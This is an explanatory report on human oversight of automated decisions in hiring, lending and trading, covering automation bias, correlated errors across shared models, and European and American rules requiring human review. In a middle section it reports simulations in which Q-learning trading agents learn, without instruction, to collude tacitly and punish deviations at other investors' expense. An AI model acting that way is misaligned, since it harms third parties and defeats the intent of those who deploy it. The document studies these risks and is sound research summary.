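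The experiment probably exaggerates how much ignoring the AI worsened the professionals' choices. The researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people the professionals were choosing from, so its recommendations were probably better than they would be for people it hadn't been trained on. This doesn't affect the finding that professionals followed both AIs equally often.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) found much heavier reliance in another hiring experiment, which gave people recommendations from a racially biased AI. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI advice chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, not an average, but it is far above 55% and suggests that a human reviewer can pass on nearly all of a system's bias.

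In a large field experiment on university admissions, by contrast, the system's scores had little detectable effect on experts. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted admission to a selective American university about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 round. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see, so they could compare similar applicants with higher and lower scores without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

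Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The university used the scores to help officers direct their attention, never to admit or reject anyone automatically.

Lee and colleagues describe the decisions as largely unaffected by which score the officers saw, but that may be too strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when the officers saw the lower score. The rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when they saw the higher score, an increase of about a tenth. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to roughly 1.1 points, or more than a quarter. The experiment rules out a large effect on most applicants, but a few dozen people may still have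 been admitted because of the choice of model.

Differences between these settings help explain why both tendencies appear. The admissions officers had detailed files and professional habits for weighing them, so one number made little difference. Someone choosing quickly between two similar candidates has much less to weigh against a recommendation. Experience with the system also matters. In laboratory studies that Lee and colleagues review, people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Other studies found that non-experts gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

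How an organisation assigns blame could also push reviewers in either direction. In the earlier formula, if accepting an error brings four times as much blame as a wrong override, and paperwork is negligible, the reviewer overrides whenever she thinks there is more than a 20% chance the system is wrong. Most of those overrides could be mistakes. A firm that responds to a scandal by punishing everyone who accepted a bad recommendation may end up with too many wrong overrides instead.

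A reviewer who can't tell which of a system's outputs are wrong is likely to accept some errors and reject some good recommendations. Telling her to be more sceptical reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second, and telling her to be more trusting does the reverse. To reduce both, she needs a better way to tell which outputs are wrong.

### Judging before seeing the score

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. In the real process, staff see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. Yet only 18% of the people RisCanvi flags as likely to reoffend do so.

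An agreement rate of 96.8% may mostly reflect staff confirming correct low-risk assessments, so it isn't necessarily alarming. The rate among flagged prisoners would be more informative. In the experiments, wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. Judging first offered some protection, but the advice could still influence them afterwards.

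Judging first also gives the firm a record of what the reviewer thought without help. If she and the system disagree on 15% of cases at first but she overrides only 1%, the firm knows that she is deferring to the system and can check who was right.

The drawback is the time it takes. In the earlier example, the recruiter would need 83 hours to judge all 1,000 job applications. She could instead judge a random 100 before seeing any scores, which would take about eight hours. The sample would include around 80 people the system had rejected, whom nobody would otherwise have considered.

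### Planted errors and random checks

A firm can also slip cases with known errors into a reviewer's work and see whether she catches them. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also makes them more common, which matters because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

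If a lender's system is wrong in 1% of cases and an underwriter reviews 200 cases a week, she will see about two errors, and if she misses them she might never find out. If the lender adds ten invented files that contain errors, she will see about 12 errors and can get immediate feedback on ten of them. The lender also learns how many of the ten she catches. But one week is too short to judge her by, because if she catches six of the ten, her true detection rate could be from about 30% to 90%.

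Planted errors only test for mistakes that someone has already thought of. A reviewer might become very good at spotting fake payslips and still miss a parsing error that nobody knew about. Planting errors has a long history in visual searches such as baggage screening, but its value in hiring and lending is much less certain.

Random checks can find unfamiliar errors. Signing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each would take 100 hours. In the same time, doctors could instead spend ten minutes on each of 600 randomly chosen claims, with the full medical record. If 10% of the refusals were wrong, the sample would put the error rate between about 8% and 12%. That estimate would be far more useful to the insurer than 300,000 signatures. Most of the people whose claims it had wrongly refused would benefit only if the insurer then corrected the list or reopened their cases. Sampling also wouldn't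 satisfy a plan that promises every customer a doctor's decision.

### Fewer cases and better information

Giving reviewers fewer cases prevents hasty errors only if they can use the extra time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took 50% longer with the 75% tool than with no tool, but made correct decisions only 3 percentage points more often. Part of that gain presumably came from the tool's advice. A smaller caseload would have done little for Cigna's doctors unless they also received the patients' records.

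It therefore makes sense to give reviewers the cases where they have information the system lacks. This was true of the car parts merchants, whose overrides helped with new products, and of the suppliers who adjusted credit for firms on which the model had little data. A system's uncertainty is a poorer guide. A score can be close to the cut-off even though the reviewer has nothing to add, or far from it because of a mistake she could correct with one phone call.

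Feedback may help with all four causes, because it gives reviewers a reason to make an effort and evidence to support them when they disagree. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Commission's research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals in the study had asked for this kind of feedback, but the experiment did not test whether it improves decisions.

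To reduce the personal burden of overriding a recommendation, a firm could ask reviewers for reasons when they reject one and also for a random sample of those they accept. It could also judge overrides by whether they were reasonable given the information available, and not only by how they turned out. These ideas are sensible but need testing, particularly because reviewers may give the same written reason every time.

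When human reviewers reliably make a good system worse at a task, Collins's advice to remove them is hard to fault on accuracy. The firm could then have them investigate complaints, where the person affected can supply the missing information. But this depends on the people affected complaining. Van Terheyden got his $350 only because he appealed twice, and he was a doctor who knew the test had been necessary.

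## What happens when many firms use the same models

When many employers screen applicants with the same model, a candidate whom the model underrates runs into the same mistake at each of them. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so a candidate whom one of them underrates has a fair chance with the next. Researchers often call relying on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. It can do harm that doesn't appear in any one firm's error rate, and an employer could fix every problem in its own review process without knowing that other employers were rejecting the same people.

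### Ten employers and one candidate

Suppose a well-qualified candidate applies to ten employers, each of which would wrongly reject her with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her with probability $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model that gives them the same answer about her, they all reject her with probability 0.3. She gets three wrong rejections on average in both cases, and an audit of any single employer would find the same error rate.

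Most real markets probably fall somewhere in between.

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 0.0006% |
| Five share a model and five judge independently | 0.07% |
| Two independent models, with five employers using each | 9% |
| One shared model | 30% |

Different models can also be partly correlated, for example because their developers used much of the same training data. In the simplest case, all ten employers make one common decision with probability $\rho$ and otherwise decide independently, so $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two of them. The chance of rejection everywhere is then

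$$0.3\,\rho + (1-\rho)\,0.3^{10}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 between employers' decisions can raise the share of candidates rejected by every employer to 3%, about 5,000 times what it would be if the decisions were independent. But if the same correlation arises because the chance of rejection varies smoothly between candidates (following a beta distribution), the share is only about 0.09%. The correlation alone therefore isn't enough to calculate how many people every employer turns away, so they have to be counted directly.

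### Rejected by every system

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics. The company screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of applications, and those applicants were unlikely to advance.

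Among people who applied to four positions, the software recommended against 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, all four would have rejected about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

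Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. But pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in every application that pymetrics screened during that time.

The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But real job-seekers don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited people to jobs connected to their actual applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

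These figures don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the records don't include job performance. Ten good recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where the pattern of rejections was close to what you would expect if each firm had decided independently. But the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed a good reason for recruiters to agree, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the difference comes from using one vendor.

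Errors are easier to identify in tasks with a known right answer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three systems would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the commands, but they were all wrong on 12.9%.

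When one system improved, it fixed relatively few of the errors that its competitors also made. Across the datasets, these shared errors made up 27% of the errors the system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. A vendor can therefore improve its average accuracy without helping many of the people whom every system fails.

### Agreement among language models

Employers that choose different language models may still make similar decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same answers even when they are wrong, and simulated how this could affect a hiring market.

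*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers. Each model chose between pairs of fictional applicants for jobs in 76 graduate occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

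Post-training made the ten models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also made them agree more, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had decided by coin toss, all ten would have rejected about one applicant in 1,000. After post-training, the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the raw ones to pick older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction.

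Some of the extra agreement is desirable, because a less suitable applicant should lose more often. The age bias is harder to excuse, and switching between those eight models wouldn't avoid it. But the models were fairly small, anyone can download them, and they had to reject someone in every choice. An employer with 1,000 applicants and a larger commercial model might get a different rate.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

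Shared models can also harm the firms that use them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

An example using one of their ranking models shows the problem. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

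| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They end up with 61.8 each, but would have had 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from the second hire, who is the algorithm's second choice when both firms use it. With separate recruiters, the second firm to hire gets a fresh opinion, and its recruiter may pick out an excellent candidate whom the first recruiter underrated.

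The loss here is only about 0.5%, though it is about 4% in an example in the paper. The loss also depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the recruiters. If the algorithm is much better, both firms gain from sharing it. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when any number of firms choose their advice selfishly, their combined hires are worth at least half as much as the best possible set. That still allows a loss of half the possible value. The result also assumes that no hire has negative value and that, for any two candidates, the advice is more likely to rank them in the right order than the wrong one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that firms can do much better if they don't simply follow the shared ranking.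 For example, a firm that expects its rivals to pursue the top ten candidates might interview the eleventh.

Raghavan has since become less worried about shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say that perhaps the most compelling objection is that shared models can prevent firms from learning. If every firm uses the same model and it underrates some kind of candidate, no firm will hire those candidates and discover the mistake, whereas a firm using a different model might. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options, separate groups that didn't share information were collectively more likely to discover the better option.

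### One signal and many sellers

In financial markets, a shared error can also make itself worse. Suppose 100 funds hold the same bond, and an ambiguous announcement gives each fund's model a 10% chance of selling by mistake. If the models err independently, about ten funds sell, and other investors can easily buy what they are selling. Twenty or more funds sell only about once in 500 announcements. If all the funds use one model, all 100 sell together after about one announcement in ten, and none sell after the rest.

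The average number of sellers is ten in both cases, so testing each fund's model separately wouldn't reveal the danger. When all the funds sell together, the price drops, and their models may treat the drop as further bad news. Funds that might have bought the bond are selling it too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that markets can work well even with naive traders, provided their errors are independent.

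CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* describes a hypothetical crisis in which thousands of AI agents misread a country's budget revision in the same way. The article, by a hydrologist with no trading experience who built a trading system with an AI coding tool, argues that regulators who survey banks will miss such amateurs. That worry about monitoring is reasonable.

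There is little direct evidence that shared AI models have caused a sell-off in a real market. Many firms' systems paused during the 2010 flash crash, but the firms had programmed those pauses themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reports that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many firms can build on, made up 17% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. That figure covers all kinds of work and doesn't show how many firms traded on the same model. Most of what researchers know about trading on shared models comes from simulations.

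### Traders that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily on that knowledge, the price moves towards the true value and their profits shrink. They would earn more if they all held back, but each could gain by trading more heavily than the others.

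The simulated traders used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Each keeps an estimate $Q(s,x)$ of how profitable action $x$ is in market state $s$, and updates it after every trade:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the next state, $\rho$ is now the weight on future profits, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new results replace old ones.

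The traders could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, earning more than they would have under competition but less than a perfect cartel would have. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid, at other investors' expense.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading by others and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, the traders learned to punish unexpected price moves with a burst of aggressive trading. This reduced everyone's profits, which made it costly to trade differently from the others. In other conditions, an aggressive trade sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck. The algorithm then gave that trade a low value and rarely tried it again, so it never corrected the mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

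All the traders ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped both patterns emerge but was not necessary. The study is a proof of concept. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one period a second. A firm could train its algorithm faster in a simulation, but it would have to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the study rules out. He has a point about the definition, which could matter in court. But investors who get worse prices still lose money, even if nobody agreed to set those prices.

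### A run on a simulated fund

A similar learning flaw produced a very different result in a simulation the European Central Bank published in May. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Withdrawing gave a small but certain return. Staying could pay more but paid nothing if the fund defaulted, and withdrawals by other investors could cause a default.

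The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's finances were strong enough that nobody needed to. Each default they experienced during training lowered their estimated value of staying, and once they stopped staying, they had little chance to correct that estimate. Excessive caution raised the traders' profits in Dou and colleagues' market, but here it left every investor worse off.

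Investors run by a language model never withdrew their money from a fund when its finances were strong. When its finances were middling, it made sense to stay if the others stayed and to leave if they left. Copies of the same model with the same instructions then made different predictions about the others and split unpredictably between staying and leaving. So using the same model doesn't guarantee the same decision, at least when the case is finely balanced.

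Surprisingly, giving each copy slightly different private information about the fund made their decisions more alike, because it gave them a reason to choose one way or the other. The Q-learning investors did not respond to such information. The fund was highly simplified, and real investors would probably use a mixture of systems and their own judgement. But the result is a good reason for regulators to ask what kind of AI firms use, as well as how many firms use it.

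### The case for sharing a model

People's mistakes are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists diagnosing skin disease were more likely than the models to be right or wrong about the same patients. But the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin, a difference the dermatologists didn't show. Human investors also sold together in the Asian crisis of 1997 and the European debt crisis of 2010, although CNA argues that they moved slowly enough for governments to step in.

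The ten-employer example also leaves out the other candidates. If the employers have ten jobs to fill, other people get the jobs that the rejected candidate doesn't. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, a shared model changes who ends up without work but not how many people do. This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for lending, because a bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend the money to anyone else.

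They also argue that bias is easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in dozens, but this is true only if the audit is detailed enough. Across all of pymetrics' positions, Black applicants' recommendation rate was 90% of White applicants', above the regulators' 80% rule of thumb. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below the 80% threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions had received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

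Firms can reduce the problem somewhat by adding their own data and cut-offs to a shared model. Pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees, yet the same applicants still faced rejection more often than chance would predict. Different cut-offs have a limited effect because anyone who falls below the lowest one falls below them all. Suppose the ten employers share a score but set different cut-offs, so that their chances of wrongly rejecting the candidate range from 12% to 48% and average 30%. All ten would then reject her 12% of the time, compared with 30% if they used the same cut-off and 6 in a million if they made independent decisions.

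A shared model would help more if it combined information from many firms. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used the average of their separate assessments hired better people than firms that each relied on their own. But somebody would have to collect those assessments, and a firm that had paid for a good one might not want to give it to competitors.

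## Laws that require a human decision

No general law in Europe or the United States requires a person to decide every job application, loan or dismissal. Most of the rules restrict decisions that software makes alone, or impose duties on firms that use them, so a firm's obligations depend on how much a person contributed. Legislators and judges have defined in different ways when that contribution is real.

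| What a person must do | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with exceptions | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force |
| Decide whether to close a platform worker's account | EU Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by 2 December |
| Review on request | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force |
| Review on request, if commercially reasonable | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
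| Hear appeals, unless the firm offers an opt-out | California's privacy regulations | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Delayed to 2 December 2027 for hiring, management and credit |
| Challenge the model | US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Current, but not binding |
| Nothing, but the lender must give reasons | US Regulation B | In force |

### A right to a human decision

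Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

Under three exceptions, a firm may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So a lender can often refuse applicants automatically if it lets them reach a human afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that the contract exception can apply even when a human could have made the decision.

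The UK has loosened the rule much further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from February 2026. A firm can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer that automatically rejects 800 applicants no longer needs one of the old rule's three exceptions. Under that rule, it would have struggled to argue that automation was necessary if a recruiter could have read the applications.

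The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers fewer decisions. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. This applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision. An automated dismissal like the one Stephen Normandin received by email from Amazon Flex would probably break the rule.

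EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Szabová (2026) reported in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that progress by August was slow and that the Czech government's draft was due to apply only from January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). Hungary had not started (CMS, *From gig to guarantee*).

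These delays matter because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. The GDPR is a regulation and applies directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can still rely on its Article 22.

### When human involvement is only symbolic

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. The authorities wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

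Amsterdam's court of appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court concluded that the human review was little more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or how much they knew, and there was no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers first.

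Uber's reviewers had formal authority, but the company couldn't prove that they had effective control. The lack of a conversation with the driver mattered because a driver may have an innocent explanation that isn't in Uber's data, and a reviewer who looks only at the data that triggered the alert will probably agree with the software.

The same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about work and fares. These scores affect people through many small decisions that don't look like dismissals.

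In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

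The judges set no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off would therefore meet the test, while one whose underwriters regularly approve low scorers might not. The same reasoning could extend to companies that sell hiring scores, although the judges ruled only on credit. Those companies would then find it harder to argue, as Workday has in Derek Mobley's American case, that the customer makes the decision.

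### One group of applicants, two American states

California and Colorado will both start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027, but they treat human involvement very differently.

California's rules cover a system only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), this means that the business uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

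In Colorado, a business can meet those conditions and still be covered by SB 26-189. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the law has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. The law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about, for example, a job or a loan, and affects the outcome.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The rules presume that a system's output influenced a decision if the system scores, ranks or recommends people and the employer looks at the output before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise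 to do so.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

In the earlier example, a company received 1,000 applications, a system rejected 800, and a recruiter read the other 200 and turned down 190. Under California's test, the 800 rejections are automated and the 190 probably aren't, provided that the recruiter's review was thorough. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably divide them the same way. Colorado's law would presumptively cover all 990. The recruiter may not have seen the scores for the 200, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) notes that using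 a tool to narrow what a decision-maker considers can also count as material influence.

Colorado's approach is better suited to how firms use scores, because it doesn't require identifying the point at which the human no longer affected the decision. It also gives employers a reason to have managers record a judgement before seeing the score, since that record would be good evidence of independent analysis.

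An employer can cite decisions that went against the system's output as evidence of human judgement. But if it encourages managers to overrule a good test to build up such a record, it may hire worse people, as the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study did. A record of how the manager reached each decision would be safer evidence than a count of disagreements.

### Review on request

A right to review costs a firm less than a duty to have a person decide every case, because only some people use it. In Colorado, a rejected applicant must get a notice within 30 days describing the decision and the automated system's role in it, and can then ask for a human review. According to Staney, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days, finish the review within 45, and not use AI in the review.

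ColoradoBiz reported after the governor signed Colorado's law that the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. The version that passed the state senate on 7 May, published by the Colorado General Assembly, also required that the reviewer have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. These conditions address several of the reasons reviewers miss errors. An August draft of the rules went further and called for employers to protect reviewers from managerial pressure, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

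The main weakness is that a firm must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* lists the factors for judging this as the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A firm that declines to provide a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

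If 5% of the company's 990 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 17 hours, roughly as long as the recruiter spent reading her 200 applications. That seems reasonable for a company that has just saved 66 hours by not reading the other 800. But if the system wrongly rejected 40 good candidates and they are no more likely than anyone else to ask, only about two of them will get a review.

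Colorado also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores, according to Zweifel-Keegan. An applicant can correct the record if a parser missed her degree, but has to ask for a review if she thinks a personality score is wrong.

In California, a covered business must either let people opt out of an automated decision and use another process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But a hiring tool is exempt if the business uses it only to assess whether someone can do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination. Many employers would describe their screening software that way, so the exemption could remove much of this protection in hiring.

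Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive entitles platform workers to written reasons for an account closure no later than the day it takes effect. If they request a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

### Overseeing the system

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as well as individual decisions. It classes AI for recruitment, for managing workers and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires employers and lenders to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

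Neither article requires someone to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. Article 14 does require a system's design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since warning professionals about discriminatory advice had no apparent effect on how often they followed that advice in the Commission's experiment.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for employment and credit systems to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, but it doesn't help someone whose case was meaningfully decided by a human who relied partly on a faulty score.

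The Platform Work Directive deals more directly with the pressure on overseers. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years. Overseers must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using it.

American bank regulators focus on the model. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge", in which experts analyse a model critically throughout its life. The experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.

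This nearly defines effective control, but the experts examine the model, not the individual borrower. They can notice that a scorecard has become less accurate, but they would not phone an applicant whose bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. The regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk. Until they issue something more specific, banks have more detailed guidance for a conventional scorecard than for an AI agent that approves loans.

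Laws on decisions about people mostly don't cover trading, since an order to sell shares isn't a decision about a person. EU rules on algorithmic trading instead require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and to monitor trading with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. Those are sensible requirements for a human on the loop, but fast alerts are not enough. Citigroup's monitoring desk received hundreds of alerts and still didn't stop the sale. The Financial Stability Board's non-binding practices for AI agents would add a human decision at some points.

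### Giving reasons

A lender in the United States can refuse a credit application without human involvement if it explains why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

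On the invented scorecard described earlier, the applicant who scored 570 lost 25 points for a missed payment, more than for anything else. Telling her the reason was "a missed payment in the past two years" would let her know what to check. "Your score was 570 and we require 580" would not be a sufficient reason.

Under the regulation's official commentary, if an application falls into the "gray band" for manual review and an underwriter then refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both the scoring system and the underwriter's assessment. A lender that narrows the band must still explain its refusals.

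In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit assessment company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

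That kind of explanation would be easy to give for a scorecard. The lender could tell the applicant with 570 points that she would have scored 595 without the missed payment. It is harder for a model in which the effect of one fact depends on many others, because removing the missed payment might raise one person's score by 25 points and another's by 3. The company can still calculate the answer for each person, so complexity is a weak excuse for refusing. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

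An applicant can sometimes spot a factual error from the reasons a lender gives her, but she can rarely tell from them whether the model treats people like her unfairly. To judge that, she would need the lender's data on many applicants.

### Whether firms comply

The best evidence on compliance with a hiring-software law comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law doesn't require a human decision, but whether it applies depends on the human's role. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

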